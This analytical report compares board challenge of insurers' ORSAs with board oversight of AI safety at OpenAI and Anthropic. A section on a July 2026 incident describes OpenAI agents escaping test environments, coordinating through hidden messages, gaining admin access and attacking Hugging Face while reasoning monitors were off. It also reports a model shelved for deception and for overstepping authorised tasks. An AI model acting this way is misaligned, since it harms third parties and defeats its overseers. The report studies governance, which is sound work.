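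This defence is partly fair, since a director can't question a policy that nobody has mentioned. Penrose also found "a culture of manipulation and concealment" among the former managers, according to Accountancy Age's *Penrose blames former Equitable management*. But a director without actuarial training could still have asked whether the company's assets covered what it had told customers their policies were worth, and who other than Ranson had checked the answer. Penrose notes in *The Equitable Life Inquiry* that some outside financial advisers were concerned about the company's position as early as 1993.

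Chris Headdon, another former chief executive, rejected Penrose's account as unbalanced. In Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose*, he blamed the House of Lords for finding a guarantee that nobody had previously thought was there. The High Court's decision gives him some support, because it suggests the final ruling was hard to predict. But Equitable was paying for the test case, so its directors could have asked what losing would cost and where the money would come from, without having to predict the ruling. An insurer's board could now ask for this as an ORSA scenario.

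The Independent reported that by the time Penrose published his report, Equitable's new board was suing 15 former directors and the former auditors. The board dropped the cases in 2005.

### How often poor management was the cause

Equitable is a single, notorious case. EIOPA has kept a database of insurers' failures and near misses since 2014. It defines a near miss as a case in which an insurer needed the supervisor's intervention to survive in its existing form, but recovered without outside money or losses to policyholders. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) analysed 180 cases from 31 countries between 1999 and 2016, of which 87 were failures, 73 were near misses and 20 were still unresolved.

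National supervisors could name up to five causes for each case. The two they named most often were a lack of skills or experience among managers or staff, and inadequate governance and controls. Supervisors also chose the main cause, or "key problem", usually only one per case. The table shows how often they chose the most common ones. Larger insurers are those with assets of at least €100 million.

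| Key problem | Larger insurers | Small insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of management or staff | 13% | 15% |
| Governance and controls | 14% | 13% |
| Misjudged technical provisions | 13% | 16% |
| Investments | 10% | 7% |

Competence and governance together account for just over a quarter of the key problems in both groups, but the true share could be higher. The Sharma report, an earlier European study from 2002, found that failures usually start with problems inside the company, often poor management, which lead to bad decisions about risk and leave the insurer exposed to an outside shock. If so, an insurer may set aside too little for claims because its managers are incompetent or its board is weak, even if the supervisor records inadequate provisions as the key problem.

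There are also reasons to think the share is too high. Supervisors chose which cases to report and judged the causes afterwards, when it is easy to call the managers of a failed company incompetent. They also have some interest in blaming the managers, because otherwise the supervision may be blamed. The database includes no healthy insurers, so it can't show how many companies with equally weak governance survived.

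Competence was the most common key problem among failures but only the fourth most common among near misses. This may mean that supervisors find it harder to rescue an insurer from bad managers than from bad investments, although the numbers are small.

None of these figures covers the board alone. The competence category covers managers and staff as well as directors, and the governance category includes every kind of failed control. The database supports the case for having someone check on management, but it can't show how often a board missed an error it could have caught.

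The data also provide little evidence on whether the ORSA has helped. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) extends the data to 219 cases, up to 2020, but most of them began before Solvency II. EIOPA believes the new rules have helped to prevent failures and acknowledges that market returns, which were mostly good, helped too, but it does not separate the two effects.

### What supervisors found in the first ORSAs

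EIOPA described the board's role in 2012 (Insurance Journal, 2012), so boards had several years to prepare before Solvency II took effect in 2016. In June 2017, EIOPA published the first European review of how boards were doing, based on national supervisors' examinations of insurers after Solvency II took effect (EIOPA, 2017). Most insurers had made good progress, but EIOPA concluded that boards had to be more active and use the ORSA more visibly in strategic decisions. Its press release gives no figure for how many boards fell short.

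Bernardino, EIOPA's chairman at the time, wrote in *Learning lessons from Solvency II* that the vast majority of insurers had procedures that involved the right people. But in many cases the risk assessment had no connection to the company's business model or management's plans. A board can approve such an assessment without much thought, because it doesn't affect the company's decisions.

German and French supervisors have described their own markets in more detail. *ORSA Reports* (2017), by Germany's financial supervisor BaFin, discusses the first two or three reports from most German insurers. BaFin often could not tell whether senior management had played an active role. Most reports contained only blanket statements that the company had met the requirements, and few explained which strategic decisions the insurer had examined in its ORSA.

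This is weaker evidence of passive boards than it seems, because BaFin read the reports that insurers send to their supervisor, which don't have to include the record of the board's challenge. A board that had debated the scenarios at length might have sent BaFin the same bland sentence as one that had signed without reading. BaFin also directed its criticism at senior management, and its later guidance describes the ORSA as a tool for the management board, so the criticism is evidence of almost nothing about the non-executives on German supervisory boards.

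The French evidence is better on both points. For *Mise en place des nouvelles règles de gouvernance* (2020), the ACPR, France's insurance supervisor, collected documents and interviewed executives, heads of control functions and the chairs of boards or risk committees. Its review covered the body that oversees management. Some boards had discussed the ORSA at length, but at a significant number of the insurers reviewed, the board did not always play an active part. In the worst cases, directors together knew too little to control the company effectively. Interviewees have good reason to describe their boards as engaged, which makes the finding more convincing. However, the ACPR did not give the percentage of insurers affected.

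More recent reviews contain less evidence on boards' part in the ORSA. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *ORSA thematic review* (2024) covers low-impact non-life insurers outside the EU, which the regulator examined between September 2023 and February 2024. According to its announcement of the findings, most insurers appeared to have appropriate frameworks, but a company can have one even if its directors ask poor questions. Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, looked more closely at boards and found both strong practices and significant weaknesses, but the findings in its *Governance under scrutiny in the insurance sector* concern boards' work in general. The clearest findings on whether directors challenge the ORSA are therefore at least six years old, and boards may have improved since.

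### Is approval a formality?

The ACPR warned insurers that the board's approval of the ORSA must not be "purely formal" and should follow a real debate with the executives. Several of the supervisors' findings may explain why approval can become a formality even when directors mean well.

Board challenge depends partly on the quality of the information directors receive. Most French boards got relevant information, but it was sometimes too dense or arrived too late for directors to absorb before the meeting. Managers did not always explain how a proposal fitted the company's own targets for risk and solvency. Finland's supervisor also found large differences in the quality of board papers.

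The figures may also be out of date. BaFin found in 2017 that many insurers carried out the ORSA late in the year using the previous year's annual accounts. A board that approved the results in November could be judging figures almost 11 months old. BaFin considered an ORSA based on old data unsuitable for strategic decisions.

Insurers' stress tests often gave directors nothing to discuss. BaFin's *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020) describes spot checks in which many tests had no material effect on the insurer's figures. Insurers often did not evaluate the results at all, or offered only a general statement such as "risk-bearing capacity continues to be satisfactory". They rarely combined investment losses with insurance losses, and only occasionally ran reverse stress tests. When a test has no material effect, the insurer may be safe or the test may have been too mild, and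 a director would have to ask for a harsher test to find out which.

BaFin also found good examples, in which insurers explained separately how a shock affected own funds and the SCR. This helps because a loss may not show in the solvency ratio. If share prices fall, an insurer's own funds might drop from €150 million to €120 million. Its SCR might also drop, from €100 million to €80 million, because it now has less money in shares to lose. The ratio is 150% before and after, but the surplus over the legal requirement has shrunk from €50 million to €40 million, and a director who saw only the ratio would have no reason to ask why.

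The ACPR found that managers at French insurers did not always tell the board when the company exceeded its limits. A minority of insurers made no plan to correct the problem when they exceeded the level of risk the board had approved. The great majority of insurers had not checked in advance that the limits for daily operations were consistent with the board's overall limits. As a result, most boards could only review risks the company had already taken.

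Board challenge also depends on who chairs the meeting. At the end of 2018, 116 of the 279 French insurers governed by the country's insurance code (about 42%) had a chair who was also one of the people running the company. A director at one of these insurers who wanted to challenge management's assessment had to do so in a meeting led by a member of management. Equitable combined different roles, with its chief executive also acting as actuary, but its directors too lacked an independent source of information.

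Supervisors look for evidence of challenge in written records, which can turn challenge into a formality. In December 2025 the Central Bank of Ireland told life insurers that board minutes should contain evidence of robust discussion and challenge, including "probing questions", according to William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland publishes final insurance newsletter for 2025*. Directors who know that a supervisor will look for such questions have a reason to ask a few for the record. The advice was about operational resilience, a company's ability to keep working through disruptions, but the same could happen with the ORSA. A change to the assessment is harder to fake, so a better test is the one in EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a presentation to Irish actuaries. EIOPA expects boards to follow up on the issues they identify and insurers to act promptly on the results.

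However, a board may approve an ORSA quickly because a committee has already examined it. The ACPR found that most boards had set up specialised committees, where directors with relevant expertise study a subject closely and report back to the full board. It considered the division of work between committees satisfactory in most cases, and the level of detail in their reports generally suitable. If a risk committee has spent three meetings on the ORSA, the full board may reasonably need only 20 minutes for it. An outsider who saw only the record of the full board's meeting could mistake the approval for a formality.

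In the first years of Solvency II, board approval was probably close to a formality at a substantial minority of insurers, mainly because directors were involved late and had poor material to work with. The reviews don't show that this was true of most boards.

### Have ORSAs changed what insurers do?

If board challenge works, some insurers should have raised capital, bought reinsurance or changed their plans because of an ORSA. EIOPA expects this, and its *Supervisory statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* lists prices, investments, capital management and protection against cyberattacks among the things an ORSA could influence. Evidence that ORSAs have led to such changes is harder to find.

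The best recent evidence concerns climate change. EIOPA (2025) reported in July that a growing number of insurers linked their climate assessments to defined management actions and considered the assessments when making strategic decisions. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) describes significant progress in bringing climate risks into the ORSA. This suggests that an ORSA can reach decision-makers. However, supervisors had been pressing insurers to analyse climate risk, so insurers may have acted to satisfy them. The finding also does not show whether directors asked for the changes or accepted what staff proposed.

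A French survey of sustainability risks, which include climate risk, is less encouraging. The ACPR found that insurers' internal ratings of the importance of these risks differed from the ratings in their ORSA reports. It also found that these risks had seldom led insurers to change the assumptions behind their technical provisions. If a company's view of a risk in its ORSA differs from its view elsewhere, the directors who approve the ORSA may not be approving the view the company acts on.

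The earlier reviews also found weak links between the ORSA and decisions. The ACPR concluded in 2020 that the insurers in its sample had not integrated the ORSA enough into setting strategy. By 2017 BaFin had received only a few ORSAs prompted by a material change in an insurer's risks. Some insurers may have had no such change so soon after the rules took effect, but the low number is not evidence that insurers were using the ORSA to rethink their plans when circumstances changed.

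None of these reviews identifies an insurer that raised capital or bought reinsurance because a director had questioned its ORSA. Such cases probably exist but go unreported, since supervisors rarely name companies and directors have little reason to publicise an error they caught in private.

### Confidential reports and no comparison group

Outsiders can't determine whether board challenge has worked, because insurers don't publish their ORSAs. Their public solvency reports describe the process but not what the directors asked, and even that description can be generic. In December 2017, EIOPA had to tell insurers that the description should include information specific to the company and do more than repeat the law.

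In early 2023, Italy's insurance supervisor appointed an administrator to run the life insurer Eurovita and temporarily stopped customers from cashing in their policies, after rising interest rates had left the company short of capital. Eurovita was subject to the ORSA rules, but the public can't tell whether its directors asked what a sharp rise in interest rates would do and accepted a reassuring answer, or never asked. The company's files, which might show this, aren't public, and EIOPA publishes the cases in its database only in anonymous, aggregated form.

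Even if researchers could read every ORSA, they would have no similar group of insurers without one for comparison, because Solvency II applied to insurers across the EU from the same day in January 2016. Insurers with engaged boards probably also have better managers and more capital, which would make board challenge look more effective than it is. Board challenge could also look less effective than it is. If a board makes its company insure fewer houses near a river and no flood comes, the decision seems only to have reduced income.

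Supervisors are best placed to find out whether board challenge has worked, since they can request the ORSA file. For a sample of insurers, they could compare the first draft of each ORSA with the version the board approved and count how often directors' questions changed the scenarios, the capital plan or the conclusion. Because a good question does not always reveal an error, they could also count cases where staff showed that the original assumption was right.

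From January 2027, small and non-complex insurers can choose to carry out their ORSA every two years instead of every year. Supervisors could compare those that switch with similar insurers that keep the yearly cycle. But this would test how often boards need to review the assessment, not whether their challenge improves it, and the results might not apply to large insurers.

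## What has board oversight changed at AI companies?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed some model releases, according to sworn testimony by its chair. These delays are the clearest effect directors have had at either OpenAI or Anthropic. The public record contains no clear case of directors changing a technical conclusion about a model's safety. Former directors of OpenAI say that before 2024 they could not rely on management to keep them informed. It is unclear whether the current directors heard in time about the problems that led OpenAI's AI agents to break into another company's systems in July 2026.

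### OpenAI's old board and the Musk trial

Most of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose, and the case was tried in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The court never decided whether the testimony about safety reviews was true. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The judge had also warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), so skipped safety reviews came up mostly as evidence about Altman's honesty.

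At the time, an internal safety board was supposed to review new OpenAI models before release. Mira Murati, then the company's technology chief, testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, because the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged Altman had released that model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one.

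Murati, an executive, testified about what Altman told her. Her testimony doesn't show that he told the directors the same thing, or that the model was unsafe. Molo asked David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that the allegation was true. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. A lawyer for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need that knowledge to judge a board's responsibilities. His reply is reasonable, since any director can ask whether a required review took place.

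Former directors gave more evidence about what the board knew. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But two directors without those ties also described a board that could not rely on management. Tasha McCauley said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour by Altman that included "his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy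 businessperson'* (2026).

Two more specific cases come from journalists, whose accounts carry less weight than sworn testimony. One appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

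In the other case, according to the same summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, that McCauley found out when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. The two accounts may share some sources, so they do not necessarily confirm each other.

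Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." He said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, and he acknowledged a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion with the directors. In these replies he was addressing his honesty in general, not a particular model or review. Murati, one of his strongest critics at the trial, also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to explain more fully why it had dismissed him.

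### What the directors did about it

The old board eventually got information without going through management. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who worked at the company, took his concerns about Altman to the independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says one or all of them asked him to collect screenshots to support his concerns. The resulting memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written it.

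In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Staff and Microsoft objected, and he returned within days. Sutskever said he had changed his mind and supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

The directors had challenged the chief executive, Sam Altman, by asking for documents instead of relying on his word, but they were not challenging a safety assessment. Dismissing a chief executive is also a poor way to correct a safety assessment. If the directors objected that a model had skipped a review, the proportionate response would have been to withdraw the model until the review was finished. Removing Altman put the whole company at risk, so the people who depended on it had strong reasons to side with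 him whatever the facts were.

After Altman's return, the board had the events investigated but did not publish a report. Altman told The New Yorker he believed every director who joined afterwards had received an oral briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that a lie. If that person is right, some directors overseeing Altman did not know what the investigation found.

The same article gives a reason to be careful with board minutes. Holden Karnofsky, a former director, objected to a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention. The article reports that this came after a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation. OpenAI disputes this and says several employees remember him abstaining. The vote was not about a model's safety, but a supervisor who relied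 on minutes for evidence that directors had challenged management could face the same problem.

### Two delays and some requests for data

There is better evidence of directors exercising oversight under OpenAI's present arrangements. Zico Kolter, who joined the board in August 2024 and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified for the defence on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for information or more data before the final review, which also caused delays, and that it had met no pushback.

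Kolter's testimony is strong evidence that the committee can slow a release, because he was under oath and had direct knowledge. However, he was describing his own committee, on behalf of a company that was defending its safety record. He told the court that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. No public source identifies the models he meant or explains why the committee wanted the delays.

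Without those details, it is unclear whether the committee changed a safety assessment or only delayed a launch. Suppose the committee received a long safety file on a Thursday for a Monday launch and asked for another week to read it. The request would be sensible, but the assessment might not change. Suppose instead that the committee doubted a test and asked the staff to repeat it with more attempts, and the new results led them to add a safeguard. Kolter's words are consistent with either case. The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret, since management might respect the committee or might not have minded a short delay.

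The requests for data are more promising than the formal delays because they concern the evidence itself. They also suggest that the committee examines safety evidence before a release, which is not in OpenAI's public summary of its Framework. But if the committee sees data only when it asks, the outcome depends on whether its members know what is missing.

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but the committee itself has no known staff. He confirmed that the foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. Molo told the jury that the hires came one month before the trial and that the foundation mostly made grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization"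 and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Not For Private Gain's concern that the committee is short of help is reasonable but unproven. The restructuring terms require the company to supply the foundation with staff and resources free of charge, and the agreement covering this is not public. The company may be lending the committee some of its own safety staff, who would know the models well but would be checking their colleagues' work.

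### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The table shows the sequence of events as Not For Private Gain reconstructs it, mostly from OpenAI's reports and its researchers' public statements.

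| Date in 2026 | What happened, and what OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents in supposedly separate test environments leave each other messages on an improvised board. A team notices such messages as early as May but does not understand their significance. |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills. They advise that stopping the test "was not required". |
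| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which happens to wipe the message board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. The agents find another way to communicate. |
| A weekend in July | About 700 agents take part in the attack. They run code on Hugging Face's servers, steal credentials and copy private code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack. Only after this does OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible. |

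The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. The company has acknowledged that the automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Hindsight makes the early signs look clearer than they were, and a few odd messages in May might not have worried anyone. The decision to resume the tests three days after the agents had crashed a server is harder to excuse. Even without any knowledge of hacking, a director who had heard about the crash could have asked what would stop the agents from doing it again.

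Nobody has established whether the committee received a warning. Its only publicly documented role came after the attack, when OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation. Before then, the company may have told the directors nothing, which would be a failure of reporting, or it may have told them about the crash and reassured them, in which case they would have failed to challenge a poor answer.

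Directors would soon stop reading reports if they were told about every server crash, so OpenAI could give staff a simple rule, such as informing the committee within a day whenever an agent leaves its test environment. In May, staff failed to understand why the event mattered, but under such a rule they would not have to understand that before reporting it.

The incident also shows a limit of the delays Kolter described, since they applied to releases and these agents did their damage during testing. Under the restructuring terms, the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked about tests. But if it mainly does a final review before launch, it will look at a model too late to prevent this kind of accident.

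### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's management has paused some work since then. In August the company determined that its Astra models might have a "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest tier in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it said that a significant number of training and testing jobs would stay on hold until it moved them to stricter security. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

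Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was inventing safeguards as it went along. In its framework, OpenAI promised an update before any model reached the critical level, and it had not revised the document since April 2025. The document still described the company's structure before the restructuring and omitted the committee's power to halt a release. The directors could have noticed this without technical help by checking the document's date and reading its commitments. The public record does not show whether any of them raised it.

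In November, OpenAI reported a second pause. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection, and requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. If the committee took part in the first review, it could ask about a model before the agents started working inside the company.

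Both decisions to pause appear in public as the company's own. OpenAI has not said publicly that the committee ordered, approved or reviewed either pause, or who decided when it was safe to resume.

The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

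In this case a technical finding stopped a product, which is what good oversight should achieve, but the explanation came from an executive, and there is no record of the board being involved. Under the company's procedure, the chief executive or a delegate would normally have made this decision. Management may have held the model back partly because it expected the committee to object, in which case the committee had some influence without acting, but the embarrassment of the summer would explain the decision equally well.

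### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

At Anthropic, the best-documented dispute is about a conclusion in the company's August 2026 risk report. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its work. In a separate estimate published on 5 November and based on Anthropic's internal data, METR found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

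Anthropic's policy has a threshold for such acceleration, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic was not admitting that the August report had been wrong. The statement came five days after METR's estimate, but the timing alone doesn't prove that METR caused it.

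Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust should have received the August report, with the internal reviewers' comments, long before now. The directors' and trustees' reactions are not public.

If an employee had written in those papers that the report understated the acceleration, the directors could have spotted the problem there. Otherwise, they would have needed to ask for the underlying data, as METR did. Anthropic left most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published version, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The directors could presumably have seen that evidence, but only if they had known to ask for it.

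The directors might have found a clue in simpler figures. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude model had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A director without a technical background could have compared those figures with the report and asked whether its account of the acceleration still made sense. That would not have settled the matter, because AI can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of progress. It is also unclear whether anyone gave the directors these figures in August.

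The threshold also appears to help trigger a compulsory outside review of a risk report, so management's own judgement about acceleration helped determine whether outsiders had to check its work. The Trust could have asked for a review even if none was required.

Anthropic's directors had a more formal role in the November statement than in the August report. US securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the registration statement for a share offering, and they can be personally liable for serious errors in it. Anthropic's policy doesn't require them to sign a Risk Report. Directors often sign amendments through a representative, so a signature doesn't prove that they discussed the threshold, but the potential liability gave them a personal reason to care whether that sentence was accurate.

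### Which cases count as challenge?

The table sorts the cases by what the evidence can support.

| Case | Best evidence | Directors' documented part | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | Sworn testimony by a former director | Objected to the lack of communication | Information did not reach directors |
| GPT-4 enhancements and the test in India | Journalism | Learned the facts later | Information did not reach directors, or was wrong |
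| Model said to have skipped review | Sworn testimony about a statement to an executive | None known | A possible failure of the review; unclear what directors heard |
| Two formal delays at OpenAI | Sworn testimony by the committee's chair | Requested them | Control over timing |
| Requests for data at OpenAI | The same testimony | Asked for more evidence | Control over timing, and possibly challenge |
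| Hugging Face | Company statements | Oversight of the later investigation | Unclear whether information or challenge failed |
| Pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra | Company statements and press reports | None known | Control by management |
| Anthropic's August report | METR's review | Should have received the report | Challenge by an outsider |

Only the requests for data might count as directors challenging a technical conclusion, and they would fully count only if the answers could have changed the assessment. METR's review is the clearest challenge of any kind, but METR is not a board and could not make Anthropic change the report.

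Failures to inform the board are better documented for the old OpenAI board than for the present one. Reporting to the board may have improved. The difference may also reflect the lack of a recent trial in which current directors had to testify about what they knew of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could clear up much of this in the mission report that its restructuring terms require it to publish at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state in that report when the committee delayed a release and how the committee learned of each incident.

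## Can a director test a technical safety conclusion?

Directors without technical training can test much of a technical safety conclusion. They can ask what the staff left out, how large a risk the results still allow, and what the company would do if the conclusion were wrong. But they usually can't tell whether a test revealed everything a model can do. Insurers' directors face a similar limit with actuarial work, but they have better aids.

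### Where directors can push

An assessment starts with a choice of scope and ends with a decision. The table gives an example of a challenge at each stage.

| What directors question | Example for an ORSA | Example for a Model Report | Technical skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Why is there no scenario with two floods in one winter? | Did anyone test the less restricted version that our own staff use? | Little |
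| Assumptions | Why do we expect reinsurers to renew our cover after a flood? | Why do we expect attackers to give up after ten attempts? | Little to ask, more to judge the answer |
| Strength of the evidence | How many years of claims support this estimate? | How many different attempts did the testers make? | Basic statistics |
| Step from evidence to conclusion | Will the next ten years' storms resemble those in our data? | Why should good behaviour in a test mean good behaviour in use? | A lot |
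| Decision | Could we survive being wrong? | Is the remaining risk worth taking, and who would bear it? | None |

Directors have the strongest case for a say in whether to accept a risk. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help an attacker, but they aren't trained to judge how much of that risk the public should bear.

The step from evidence to conclusion is the hardest to challenge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for inferring safety from a test. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. The test inputs must resemble those the model will receive in use. Good results must reflect a general property of the model, not just an ability to pass this test. A director can check whether the sample is large enough with a calculator, but judging the other two conditions requires knowledge of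 how models behave.

Asking a question is also easier than judging the reply. A director might ask why staff expect attackers to give up after ten attempts, and staff might reply that users of the previous model did. Without any training, the director can notice that the new model may be more useful to attackers, which would give them more reason to persist. But the director may not be able to tell whether the staff's next answer is right.

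### What each board has to work with

| Aid | Insurer's board | AI company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Past losses | Decades of claims for common risks such as car accidents | Few or no past cases of the worst harms |
| Yardstick | The standard formula | No common formula; developers choose their own tests and limits |
| Profession | Actuaries, with exams and professional standards | No comparable profession for people who test models |
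| Headline figure | The solvency ratio | A mixture of test scores, descriptions and risk categories |
| Time | Usually a year between assessments | Often a few months between major models |
| Behaviour under study | A storm can't tell that an actuary is modelling it | A model may recognise a test and act differently |

Jonas Schuett explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that many AI risks have no precedent, so developers have little historical data and often rely on forecasts. He considers their methods much less sophisticated than those of the nuclear and aviation industries. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

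Directors would also have little time to test a conclusion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a board that meets quarterly would have about one meeting per model.

The insurer's advantage is smaller for its worst risks. Nobody has enough comparable data to observe a one-in-200-year loss directly, so actuaries also have to extrapolate. Having an actuary did not protect Equitable Life, where the same person was chief actuary and chief executive.

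Unlike an insurer, which cannot rerun last winter's storms, an AI developer can repeat a test thousands of times and change one detail to see what happens. A director who doubts a result can therefore ask for new evidence and may get it within days.

### What 1,000 clean runs can show

Suppose a developer wants to know whether users can trick its new model into helping them attack a power grid. Staff make 1,000 attempts, an automated grader finds no failures, and the draft Model Report concludes that the safeguards work.

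If each run independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)^1000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37%, so a test with no failures hardly rules that rate out. The chance falls to 5% at a failure rate of about 0.3%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact bound for n runs without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.299% for 1,000 runs. In large samples the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety staff use this "rule of three" when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The bound means that if the true failure rate were higher,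 fewer than one in 20 such 1,000-run tests would show no failures. It does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below 0.3%. A director can ask, "What is the highest failure rate that would fit this result?"

The answer assumes 1,000 separate attempts. If the staff wrote only ten prompts and ran each 100 times, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they have only ten results. The upper bound is then 26%. So the director should also ask how many of the attempts were really different.

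A failure rate of 0.3% can mean many failures when a model is widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. This is a first approximation that assumes uses are independent and conditions stay the same. Over a million comparable uses, a rate of 0.3% gives 3,000 failures. The test can't rule out that many, though the true number may be zero.

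The word "comparable" matters because most people never ask a model to attack a power grid. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such an attempt, a million conversations contain 1,000 attempts, and the bound allows only about three to succeed. The director's question is therefore how many attempts of this kind to expect and how many successes the board could accept. Suppose the board would accept at most ten successes in a million attempts, or 0.001%. To support that limit with clean results alone, the staff would need 300,000 runs, since 3 ÷ 300,000 is 0.001%.

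*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the general point that very small failure rates take very many trials to demonstrate. It adds that for agents working through a task in stages, a record without failures puts an upper limit on the overall risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a shortcut that estimates how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses the pattern across queries to forecast risk at a much larger scale. A lay director can't check the mathematics of such a forecast but can ask how the last one compared with what happened after the launch.

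The grader may also miss failures. If it catches half of them, a true failure rate of 0.6% looks like 0.3%, so the bound doubles to 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million comparable uses. The bound is 3/n divided by the share of failures the grader catches. The director can ask, "How often does the grader miss a failure, and how do we know?" Staff could find out by giving the grader 100 responses that experts have already judged harmful. If it catches only 50, the report should use the doubled bound. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as harmful advice in a rare language, the clean result provides no bound for that kind.

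All of this assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. If it doesn't, the bound applies only to tests. A model that fails 0.1% of the time in tests could fail just as rarely in use, or half the time, and neither a multiplier nor another 10,000 tests of the same kind would give the director the rate in use. The director should ask, "What evidence do we have that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested?"

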